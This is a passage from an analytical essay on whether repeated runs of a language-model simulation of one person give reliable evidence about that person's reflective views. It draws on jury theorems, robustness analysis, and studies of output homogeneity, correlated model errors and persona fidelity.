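The researcher's choices partly determine what counts as shared error and what counts as run noise. For their multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues changed the worked examples in the prompt from sample to sample, so the influence of any one set of examples counted as variance. If all of Ruth's runs use the same wording of the question, any effect of that wording is part of B. Varying the wording between runs turns some of this effect into noise, which averages out. That is worth doing, but it doesn't remove the shared error that comes from the model's weights and the record.

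### Juries that share their evidence

People have long made the same mistake in the mathematics of voting. Under the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, the chance that the majority is right quickly approaches certainty as the jury grows, provided that each juror is more likely than not to be right and the jurors' votes are independent. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that if jurors are right only 51% of the time, the majority in a jury of 100,000 would be wrong about once in eight billion cases. They treat this as a sign that something is wrong with the premises.

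The problem is independence, which can fail even if the voters never communicate. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and stops them from talking to each other. The economists still read the same misleading bank balance sheets and rely on the same theories about credit markets. The same weather may even give them all headaches. If some of them are wrong, the others probably are too. Ruth's runs likewise share a record, the assumptions in the model's weights, and incidental features of the prompt.

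In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) assume that the truth affects the evidence, the evidence affects the votes, and the votes are independent only once the evidence is fixed. They also assume that each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the chance that its majority matches that ideal interpretation approaches certainty, but the chance that the verdict is true approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading, and adding jurors can't raise it further.

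For Simulator B from the two-simulator example, the record is right in 70% of cases like Ruth's, and a single run is right in 68%. Suppose both answers are equally likely at the outset and ten runs all agree. In Condorcet's model, the runs count as ten independent jurors who are each right 68% of the time, so their unanimous answer is 99.9% likely to be correct. In Dietrich and List's model, it is 70% likely to be correct. They point out that if a court requires 95% certainty to convict and the evidence cannot support that much, even a unanimous jury of ten million would not be enough.

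Even this is too favorable to a single simulator. Dietrich and List's jurors share their evidence, but each interprets it better than chance, whatever the evidence is. Ruth's runs also share an interpreter, the simulator. If the simulator's weights lead it to misread this record, each run is more likely than not to be wrong about what the record supports, and adding runs makes a wrong majority more likely.

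The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents this as a general tension. Votes are independent only if one holds fixed everything that influences them all. But some combinations of evidence and circumstances are bound to be misleading, and under those the typical voter does worse than chance, so independence and competence in every circumstance hardly ever hold together. A more modest theorem assumes that voters beat chance by any given margin more often than they fall short of it by that margin. Larger groups are then still more reliable than smaller ones, so extra runs still help. But the chance that the majority is right approaches a value below 1, roughly how often the shared circumstances point towards the truth. For Ruth, that is how often this simulator, given records like hers, leans the way the person would, and her thousand runs together provide only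 one case of this.

Krishna Ladha's work on correlated votes, which Dietrich and Spiekermann extend, leads to the same conclusion. One of his jury theorems, from 1993, concerns voters whom an observer cannot tell apart. It relies on Bruno de Finetti's result that an endless series of such votes behaves like repeated flips of one coin whose bias somebody picked at random beforehand. Ruth's runs behave like flips of such a coin, and its bias was picked only once, however many runs there are.

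Jury theorems also presuppose a correct answer, here V, that doesn't depend on the voting. Idealizing subjectivism makes V depend on Ruth's own attitudes, but it can still meet this condition as long as the simulation doesn't determine those attitudes. If her reflection has no definite endpoint, there is no V for the runs to estimate, and their agreement is evidence only about the simulator.

### Spreading the runs over several simulators

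A researcher planning 100 runs might do better to take ten from each of ten simulators. If the simulators' shared errors are independent of one another, averaging reduces their variance from 1 to 0.1. Run noise adds 4/100, for a total error variance of 0.14. The remaining variance of V is then 0.14/1.14, or 0.12, compared with 0.51 for 100 runs of a single simulator.

This result depends heavily on the simulators' shared errors being independent of one another. If the shared errors of any two simulators have a correlation of 0.6, the average of ten has a variance of (1 + 9 × 0.6)/10, or 0.64. Adding the noise brings the error variance to 0.68, and the remaining variance of V is 0.68/1.68, or about 0.40. Even an unlimited number of such simulators would leave 0.375.

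Some correlation is unavoidable when all ten simulators read the same interview, because an untypical week in Ruth's life would mislead them all. If the whole 0.6 came from flaws in the record, choosing different simulators would not lower it. Developers also train their models on overlapping text with similar methods, and how much this makes different models err alike has to be measured.

Scientists who work with imperfect models have argued about this kind of agreement since the 1960s. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the ecologist Richard Levins observed that every model in his field rests on false simplifications. He proposed building several models with different simplifications and trusting the results they shared, since those probably didn't depend on any one falsehood. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. This method became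 known as *robustness analysis*.

The philosopher William Wimsatt developed the idea in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), and warned that robustness can be illusory. His example was group selection, the theory that natural selection can favor some groups of organisms over others. A series of mathematical models had led to the same conclusion, that group selection could have an effect only in rare conditions. The models looked independent because different people had built them for different purposes. But the biologist Michael Wade found that they shared simplifying assumptions that biased them against group selection, and his experiments with flour beetles showed strong effects.

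Climate models are a harder case because they share some assumptions for good reason. They all draw on the same physics and often on the same methods of approximation. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Wendy Parker looked for conditions under which agreement among them would make a prediction likely to be true, or at least deserve significantly more confidence. She concluded that the arguments she examined did not show that the models of the day met those conditions. The predictions can still be credible because they can have other support, such as the physics and the models' record against past observations. Ruth's simulators have much less such support.

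Levins's method at least requires different lies. A thousand runs of one simulator repeat the same one.

### When the prior is right about people

Calling the simulator's prior an error may seem unfair. The simulator learned it from what a great many people wrote about promises, loyalty and death, so the prior is information about human beings. If we know little about Ruth, the best guess is that she resembles other people, so perhaps a researcher should welcome the prior's influence on every run.

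In statistics, a precise version of this is *shrinkage*, which means pulling a noisy estimate for an individual towards the group average, with a stronger pull for noisier estimates. This makes each estimate less faithful to that individual's data but lowers the average error across the group.

Suppose the researcher simulates a large population, with 100 runs per person. Each person's runs share one error, drawn separately for each person. The average of a person's runs then has an error variance of 1.04. The best shrinkage multiplies this average by 1/2.04, or about 0.49, which moves it roughly halfway towards the population mean of zero. The table compares the shrunken average with the raw average and with a simulator that ignores every record and always answers zero. The first three columns of figures are mean squared errors.

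| Method | Everyone | A person at 0 | A person at 2 | Correlation with people's real positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the population mean | 1.00 | 0 | 4.00 | none |
| Raw average of 100 runs | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.70 |
| Average shrunk by about half | 0.51 | 0.25 | 1.29 | 0.70 |

The objection holds for the first column. Shrinkage halves the average error, and answering with the population mean does slightly better than the raw average of 100 runs. The population mean's error variance is one fifth that of a single run, which is 5.

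But the last column shows no gain from the prior. Multiplying everyone's estimate by 0.49 doesn't change their order, so the correlation with people's real positions stays at 0.70. The simulator that always gives the population mean doesn't distinguish between people, although its runs agree perfectly and its average error is respectable. Anyone who judged simulators by average error alone might prefer it to one that had learned something about each person. Its errors are largest for unusual people. For someone at 2, its error is 4, almost four times that of the raw average.

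The earlier figures for Ruth already account for what the prior contributes, because her starting variance of 1 assumed that the researcher knew the population mean and was uncertain only about how she differed from it. Suppose instead that the researcher doesn't know the mean, which adds a variance of 3, for a total of 4. A simulator that has learned the mean perfectly and always gives it as its answer would reduce the variance from 4 to 1. This is a large gain, but it comes only from knowing the base rate, and one run would provide all of it. The remaining variance of 1 is the uncertainty about how Ruth differs from the average person.

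The calculation also assumes that the simulator's mean is correct. The people who write about promises to the dead aren't a random sample, and post-training may shift the mean further. If the constant answer were 1.5 units from the true mean, its average squared error would rise from 1 to 3.25, which is worse than if the researcher had ignored both the record and the simulator and guessed the true mean.

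How much this matters depends on the purpose. To estimate what a whole public would conclude on average, one may need little more than an accurate population mean, because individual differences largely cancel. Leike's simulated mini-publics come closer to this purpose than Ruth's case does, although their participants must disagree realistically to work out compromises. For idealizing subjectivism, only Ruth's own reflection counts, and if a simulator is right about nine in ten retired nurses, its runs can agree just as strongly about the tenth, whom it gets wrong.

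## How alike language models' answers are

The worked example for Ruth used assumed values for how much error her runs share and how strongly the errors of different simulators are correlated. Researchers have measured similar quantities in real language models, though on questions unlike hers. Repetition within one model helps explain why a thousand runs of one simulator agree, and similarity across models makes it less effective to spread the runs over several simulators. In both cases, *homogeneity* means similarity beyond a stated baseline, since any two sensible answers to the same question share something. Much of the disagreement about the evidence is over which baseline to use.

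### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended prompts drawn from 26,000 real requests to a chatbot, and give detailed results for 25 of the models. One prompt asks for a motto for a social media page, another for a metaphor about time. Each model answered each prompt 50 times. The sampling settings allowed considerable variation. The temperature was 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and top-p was 0.9, which at each step excludes only the least likely words, those making up the last tenth of the probability.

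Jiang and colleagues compared the answers using an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. For each model and prompt, the researchers averaged the similarity over all pairs among the 50 answers. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, while randomly paired answers, mostly to different prompts, scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

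Answers from different models were almost as close. The average similarity for a pair of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case, and two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto word for word. For each prompt, the study pooled all 1,250 answers from the 25 models and picked the 50 most alike. Those 50 came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own distinctive answer.

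In the study's main example, models answer a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the answers form one large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around weaving.

### The reanalysis

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, checked these results on new data and on answers that the original team shared with them. They first asked 15 more recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and used a language model to identify what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. Weaving appeared in 13.6%, less often than sculptors and pickpockets, and many other images were rarer still. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some answers gave several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one,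 the river's share was 85.1%.

In the answers from 43 of the original study's models, the river's share was even higher, at 90.2%, and weaving's was only 3.3%. The answers therefore have one dominant idea and many minor ones, rather than two clusters. Time was also a favorable example. Schaeffer and colleagues tried eleven other topics, such as friendship and food, and answers about time varied the least by the original study's measure of repetition within a model.

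Their more important objection is to the 0.8 threshold. Two answers to one prompt share a topic, some vocabulary and a format, so they will be closer than answers to unrelated prompts. Jiang and colleagues describe their random pairs as only a reference for the scale, but they offer no other baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified different ideas both by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model read the answers.

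| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, as the original study reported them | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, according to the clustering | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, according to the language model | 54% | 20% |

The first row comes from a test in which the original study used a sampling method meant to increase variety. A similarity above 0.8 appears to be weak evidence that two answers share an idea. But the original study's pairs exceed 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so the answers still show some convergence against this stricter baseline.

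The finding about the 50 most similar answers also lacks a baseline. If the models were completely interchangeable, a random 50 of the 1,250 answers would come from about 22 models. The 50 most similar answers came from eight models, which is between 22 and the minimum of one, but nobody has calculated what number to expect from 25 truly different writers.

Jiang and colleagues showed that models repeat themselves a lot on open-ended prompts. The reanalysis reproduced this with newer models, whose answers had an average similarity of 0.805 within each model. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt, and that the two-cluster description is wrong. They don't claim that models are diverse, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. Neither team has a matched set of human answers. People have compared time to a river since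 Heraclitus, so finding that comparison in 80% of answers might reflect a fault in the models or how people usually write about time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

For Ruth, it hardly matters whether the remaining answers form a second cluster. Fifteen models from three developers gave the same idea in about four fifths of their answers, though the prompt contained nothing about anyone's values. If the prompt had begun with a person's record, the same agreement would have looked like a finding about that person.

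### Comparisons with people

Two other studies do compare models with people. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to people and to a broad set of language models. The models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did, even after controlling for the structure of the answers.

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) used 390 prompts in 13 languages, each with about three answers already written by volunteers. They sampled 50 answers to each prompt from each of 23 models with public weights. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people. All three figures include the effect of a shared topic, since everyone answered the same prompts.

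The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, which could distort the comparison. To check this, Davey and colleagues used a measure that only counts shared four-character sequences, and cut every answer to 500 characters. The gap between one model's repeated answers and the people's answers barely changed. They didn't run these checks on the comparison between different models, which rests on one embedding model. Basque was an exception in that comparison, because the people's answers were more alike than those of different models. Some of the smallest models produced incoherent text outside English, which makes them look more varied than they are.

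Comparing different models with different people (0.750 against 0.657) is fairer than comparing one model's repeated answers (0.857) with single answers from several people. A person who could forget their first answer would presumably repeat themselves too. To judge whether Ruth's runs are too repetitive, we would need to know how much she would vary if she went through the same reflection many times, but she can't start afresh each time.

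Embedding similarity is also a poor measure of whether essays reach the same conclusion. If Ruth decides to break the promise in one essay and to keep it in another, both would still discuss the same dead friend, living person and duties, and their similarity could easily be above 0.8. Essays could also reach the same conclusion through very different reasoning.

### Shared errors across developers

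Questions with known answers avoid this problem, because researchers can count how often two models give the same *wrong* answer and compare that with chance. Kim, Garg and colleagues did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public collections of multiple-choice results. In the first, from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the second, from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

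Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on errors somewhat more often. More accurate models also agreed on errors more often, even after accounting for those factors. The regression on the HELM data implies an agreement rate of about 74% for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. A researcher who picks the best simulator from each of several developers may therefore end up with simulators whose errors are unusually similar.

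Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong on a test of Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because that option was attractive. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote didn't show which one.

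*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used a much stricter baseline. For each pair among 38 models, the researchers used the other 36 to estimate how likely models in general are to choose each question's wrong answers, and corrected for it. On their scale, 0 is the amount of shared failure expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Averaged over ten benchmarks, scores ranged from about 0.09 for the pairs whose writing had the least structure in common to 0.17 for the pairs with the most. They measured shared structure by how well a compression program could shorten two answers together. The excess over chance may come from failing on the same questions, choosing the same wrong answers, or both.

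This correction removes too much for Ruth's purposes. If every available model tends to give the same wrong answer, all her simulators share that error, even if it is normal for language models. The correction is useful for finding which models fail together more than usual. Tieman and Markou's results suggest that reading models' answers is of little help in choosing simulators that fail differently. They asked the models to respond to the 100 prompts from the Artificial Hivemind study. Pairs whose answers were close in meaning had an average shared-failure score of 0.141 on the benchmarks, compared with 0.139 for pairs whose answers were far apart.

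Two further studies used numerical answers, which are closer to the scale positions in Ruth's worked example. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. The study cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other research, and because forecasters share some error whenever an event surprises everyone.

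*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) collected about 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.906 when they came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. By the formula for the effective number of runs, 30 answers from one model are equivalent to 1.10 independent answers, and 30 answers with the cross-model correlation are equivalent to 1.65. The worked example assumed a correlation of only 0.2 between runs, which allowed the equivalent of up to five independent runs.

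Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. Combining five models of similar accuracy gave an error 6.6% lower than combining each model only with copies of itself. But none of the 4,928 mixtures of models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested was significantly better than a group made up entirely of copies of the most accurate model.

These were fairly small models with their reasoning modes turned off, and newer ones may behave differently. A Fermi question also tests knowledge, so part of the correlation may arise because all the models lack the same fact. The error in a simulation of Ruth has other sources and could be more or less correlated than this. Still, averaging failed almost completely even though the answers had no influence on one another. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the errors of different answers were uncorrelated once they held the question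 fixed.

### Why models give similar answers

One proposed cause is overlapping training text. Developers gather much of their pretraining text from the web, and *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to large shared collections such as those derived from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two models that train on the same pages will learn the same associations and mistakes. Even if they trained on entirely different pages, both would pick up whatever is common in human writing, such as comparing time to a river.

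Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested whether repetition begins this early. They took a Llama model that had only been pretrained and trained it to follow instructions, using about 950 general examples and 30 examples of how to write a metaphor. None of the examples mentioned the topics or images to be tested. The model still used certain images more often than others for time, nostalgia, doubt and language. Next, they added an odd example for each topic, such as "time is a sandwich". The model did not pick up the sandwich image, and 48% of its metaphors for time were about rivers. When they instead added a single example that matched the model's most common image for a topic, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic.

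Later training can evidently strengthen a preference much more easily than it can create one, although the odd metaphor did take hold after five to seven repetitions. Fortier and colleagues also got similar convergence from models with no instruction training, just by prompting them suitably. This is good evidence that pretraining creates preferences, but weaker evidence that overlap between developers' training text makes their models alike, because the experiment did not vary the overlap. How often an image occurs in the training text did not by itself predict whether a model would favor it.

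Another proposed cause is preference training, the part of post-training that uses people's ratings of answers. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), which draws on work by Zhang and colleagues, raters tend to favor answers that already have a high probability under a pretrained model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this *typicality bias*, because the raters do prefer typical answers.

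Such a bias can turn a majority into near-unanimity. Preference training commonly maximizes a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reward includes a bonus proportional to the logarithm of each answer's starting probability. The optimal result of training is then to raise each starting probability to some power greater than 1 and rescale them so that they add up to 1. If the starting model would have let Ruth break the promise in 70% of runs, and the power is 3, the share rises to 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or 93%, with no change in her record or in anyone's judgment of which conclusion is better.

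Reward models, which score answers during this training, have a related weakness. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers and compared them with reward models' scores. The scores matched the ratings less well when the answers were of similar quality or the raters disagreed. Answers to questions like Ruth's are likely to be similar in quality or to divide raters, so training on those scores could push a model towards one answer when people would accept several.

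Researchers disagree about how much preference training contributes to the similarity in practice. Fortier and colleagues examined two families of models at each stage of training and found that most of the similarity was already there after instruction training, and that preference training then increased it slightly. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that in some other families the largest loss of variety comes during preference training. It also reports that on some data models vary more than the people they are meant to match.

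Training on other models' outputs is the cause with the least direct evidence. A model trained on text from another developer's model can reproduce that model's patterns. Each round of such training can also lose rare answers, particularly if someone selects the best outputs before reusing them. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) demonstrated this loss with simple statistical distributions. When each generation learned only from selected outputs of the previous one, the least common component of a mixture vanished or nearly vanished. Keeping the earlier data slowed the loss but didn't stop it.

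That experiment shows how variety could disappear, but not that commercial models became alike in this way. Jiang and colleagues mention synthetic data as one possible explanation for the similarity between models from different developers, but they cannot check this because the training details are secret. Kim and colleagues found a suggestive case on the HELM leaderboard, where a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Neither company has published any connection between the two.

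### What sampling settings and prompts can change

A researcher can make a model's answers more varied by raising the temperature, which evens out the probabilities of the possible next words, but this may not be enough. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models that should have chosen equally often among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of cases. On some prompts, the odds in favor of the preferred option were over a million to one (a gap of more than 14 nats in log probability). At a temperature of 2, they would still be about a thousand to one.

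More varied answers are also not necessarily more accurate. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature for four models from 0.4 to 1.0, the answers to a typical question became about four times as spread out, but the error of a team of ten changed by around 1% at most. When the models discussed their answers, the spread fell by 93%, but the error common to all answers from a model stayed almost the same. A researcher who looked only at agreement would have thought the discussion helped a great deal.

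Rewording the prompt has clearer effects. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the request for a metaphor. One asked for originality and an unexpected domain, another told the model to avoid what most language models would write, and another began by telling it that it was a poet known for startling images. The poet version raised the variety of the pooled answers from 43.7 to 120.2 on a measure of how many independent directions their embeddings spread out in. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea made up about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify, down from 48%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and twice as many answers were impossible to classify. The researchers did not test whether the metaphors were good.

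*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes *verbalized sampling*, in which the user instead asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, then draws one according to those probabilities. This helps because models can often describe a range of answers better than they can produce it through repeated sampling. For example, the simulator might give a 70% probability that Ruth decides to break the promise, even though 95% of her runs end with that decision.

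The 70% would still be the simulator's estimate, and would need checking against real people just as much as the 95%. The prompts that increase variety provide even less evidence about Ruth. An instruction to avoid the usual answer might lower her count from 950 to 600 without adding any information about her. The count would then depend partly on how the researcher worded the prompt.

### From open prompts to detailed records

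None of these experiments gave the models a detailed record of a person. A request for a metaphor about time leaves nearly everything to the model's own preferences, so it is close to the best case for finding repetition. The single sentence about a poet changed the models' answers considerably, and Ruth's two-hour interview, which supplies much more material, might change them more. But a simulator may give its usual answer on questions the record doesn't cover, such as promises to the dead in Ruth's case.

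Personas can also differ greatly from one another even if each gives similar answers across its own runs. In the experiments on open prompts and test questions, every model answered the same questions without being given any person's record, so the similarity of their answers does not show that personas built from detailed records would converge.

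## Whether simulated people vary as real people do

To test whether personas differ from one another as people do, researchers simulate every member of a large sample and compare the simulated answers with the real ones. The personas can fail in three ways. Their average answer can be wrong, their answers can vary too little, or the simulator can get the relationship between people's records and their opinions wrong, so that the personas disagree for different reasons than the people do.

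### How a stereotype passes for information

A wrong link between a trait, such as profession, and people's conclusions is the hardest failure to notice. Suppose 100 nurses and 100 bankers reflect on promises to the dead, and 60 of the nurses but only 40 of the bankers conclude that it is permissible to break them. A simulator has every nurse's persona conclude that it is permissible and every banker's persona conclude that it is not. Half of the real people and half of the personas conclude that it is permissible, so the simulator gets the average and the overall spread right. But the correlation between profession and conclusion is 0.2 among the people and 1 among the personas, and the simulator is wrong about 80 of the 200 people.

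A good opinion poll would be enough to reveal a wrong average or too little spread. To detect the stereotype, a researcher needs both a record and an answer from each person. Trying a few different records would expose Simulator A, because it would give the same default answer each time. When the problem is a stereotype, that test might mislead the researcher, because the conclusions would change with the record.

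The stereotype is part of the simulator's prior, so all of Ruth's runs would repeat it, and we would learn from her 950 only that she had been a nurse.

### Personas built from a few attributes

*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) traces the early history of "silicon samples", simulated respondents that stand in for survey participants. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave models such as GPT-3 first-person descriptions based on the demographics of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. They compared the simulated and real answers within broad groups, such as supporters of one party, and saw promise in the method. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers with the opinions of 60 demographic groups, on topics from abortion to automation. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) then found that simulated averages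 could be close to the real ones even when the answers varied too little. The relationships between people's characteristics and their opinions were also often wrong, and sometimes reversed.

Li and colleagues examined both problems in more detail by describing 395 personas to GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models, one for each combination of sex, race, education and religion that occurred in the 2020 ANES. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer on abortion and on unauthorized immigration. For abortion, GPT-4 put more than 95% of the probability on a single answer in 80% of the groups. Only 40% of the groups in the survey were that united. For immigration, GPT-4's answers were nearly unanimous in almost every group, while survey respondents' answers were nearly unanimous in 30% of the groups.

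The survey figures probably overstate how much people in the real groups agree. The roughly 6,500 respondents were divided among 395 groups, an average of 16 per group. Many groups must have been much smaller, and small groups are more likely to be unanimous by chance, with a single respondent always counting as unanimous. The true difference in variety between real and simulated people is therefore likely to be larger than these percentages suggest.

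The link between records and opinions was also unstable. When GPT-4's personas had up to three attributes, its most common answer was that a woman should always be able to choose an abortion. When Li and colleagues added religion and combined the groups in their real proportions, the most common answer became that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or to save the woman's life. About half of the real respondents chose the first answer and 23% the second. The real respondents already had these religions, so mentioning them shouldn't change the population's overall opinion. GPT-4 evidently gave religion far too much weight when the prompt mentioned it. Mentioning in Ruth's record that she goes to church could shift her count for the same reason.

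Free-form answers show similar problems. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) recruited 3,200 people and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. They asked some participants what it is like to be a member of their own group in America today, and what they thought about political questions such as immigration. Others answered as they imagined a member of the group would. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two smaller models answered each question 100 times from the perspective of each identity.

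The models' answers varied less than people's for nearly every identity, on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three. Raising GPT-4's temperature didn't solve the problem, because the text became incoherent before the answers varied in meaning as much as people's did.

Because Wang and colleagues had collected both self-descriptions and outsiders' imitations, they could test which of the two the personas resembled. For the question about life in America, they made 24 comparisons, using six measures of similarity and four models. Simulated White people were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to self-descriptions in 23 of these, simulated people with impaired vision in 18, and simulated non-binary people in 16. On political topics, though, simulated White people were closer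 to the imitations in only 15 of 48 comparisons.

In one such imitation, GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision. It wrote that it might see the issue differently because it could not fully see pictures of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because text on the web rarely states its author's identity, so a passage that mentions blindness may well be by a sighted person writing about blind people. In support, they found that typical names of Black men and women often produced answers closer to the group's own than explicit labels did. The words "retired nurse" in Ruth's prompt might likewise bring in what other people believe about nurses. But these were models from 2023 working from a label alone, and Ruth's record contains two hours of her own words.

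### Simulations of particular people

The most important change since the early studies is that researchers now build *digital twins*, which simulate particular individuals using detailed records, and test each twin against the person it represents. In the current version of their study of 1,052 Americans, Park and Bernstein used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to compare several kinds of record for the same people. They withheld the answers the simulator had to predict and excluded questions that overlapped with the interview.

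The table gives the results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey. The third column shows each accuracy divided by 79.5%, the accuracy with which participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The last column gives the correlation with people's scores on the Big Five personality traits.

| What the simulator received | Accuracy | Relative to people's own consistency | Correlation on personality |
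|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the most common answer for everyone) | 59.3% | 75% | – |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 0.73 |
| A paragraph by the participant | 59.7% | 75% | 0.75 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 0.82 |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% | 87% | 0.83 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 0.86 |
| The participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 0.95 |

In the first row, a method that gives everyone the same answer reaches 75% of people's own consistency, and simulations based on demographics barely improve on it. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) compares the study's earlier figure of 85% with about 70% for demographics alone, and takes the difference of roughly 15 points as the best available estimate of what an interview adds to a demographic stereotype. In the newer results the difference is 11 points. A score of 87% is only about halfway from that 75% baseline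 to the participants' own consistency. Simulations that use both interview and survey answers cover about two thirds of that distance.

Demographic simulations reached a correlation of 0.73 on personality, but their average error was the same as if they had predicted the sample's average scores for everyone. Part of the correlation probably arises because most people score higher on certain traits than on others, a pattern a simulator can reproduce without any information about the individual.

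For survey questions with ordered answers, such as degrees of agreement, the correlation between simulated and real answers was 0.64 with interview and survey data combined. The participants' own answers, given two weeks apart, had a correlation of 0.76. After correcting for inconsistency in both the participants and the simulator, Park and Bernstein estimate the underlying correlation at 0.74.

That correction also lets us estimate how consistent the simulator was. The standard formula divides the raw correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, here the participants' 0.76 and the simulator's correlation with itself on a repeat run. Solving for the simulator's reliability gives about 0.98, though rounding and averaging over many questions make this approximate. The simulator therefore agreed with itself almost perfectly while its correlation with the people was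 only 0.64, a gap that repeated runs alone would not have shown.

The same study measured all three ways in which a set of personas can fail:

| Measure | People | Demographics only | Interview and survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the average answer, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Spread of answers relative to people's | 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and political ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
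| Average correlation between pairs of attitudes | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

Richer records removed at least half of each distortion. The remaining distortions are still large, particularly in the last two rows, which concern the links between opinions. Being conservative predicts a persona's other attitudes considerably better than it predicts a real person's. Even with two hours of someone's own words, a simulator makes them more typical of their political side than they are.

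Park and Bernstein also repeated two tests from Peng and colleagues, who had reported that simulated individuals resemble a generic or stereotyped person more than the real one. One test compares each simulation's answers with those the model gives when it knows nothing about the person. Demographic simulations matched these generic answers 75% of the time and the real person's answers 61% of the time. Simulations given interview and survey data were closer to the real person, matching their answers 73% of the time and the generic answers 64% of the time.

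The other test replaces the generic answers with a stereotype, which is the model's prediction from the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. Simulations based on a self-written paragraph agreed with the stereotype 15.6 percentage points more often than with the person. Simulations based on the richest records agreed with the person more often than with the stereotype, but by only 3.6 points. Some agreement with the stereotype is correct, because people sometimes fit it. Still, 3.6 points is a small margin for such detailed records, and it is an average over many questions, including ones on which the record was informative.

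### What richer records leave out

An interview helps most when it contains the answer or something close to it. According to Park and Bernstein, the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and give some basis for inferring the answer to about four more. For the other half, and perhaps for Ruth's question, the simulator has to rely mostly on its general assumptions.

More interview text adds little accuracy. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so the remaining fifth kept about three quarters of the improvement over demographics. Bullet-point summaries did almost as well as the full text, at 68.7%. Adding survey answers to the interview helped more, raising accuracy by about three points, because the surveys and interviews covered partly different things.

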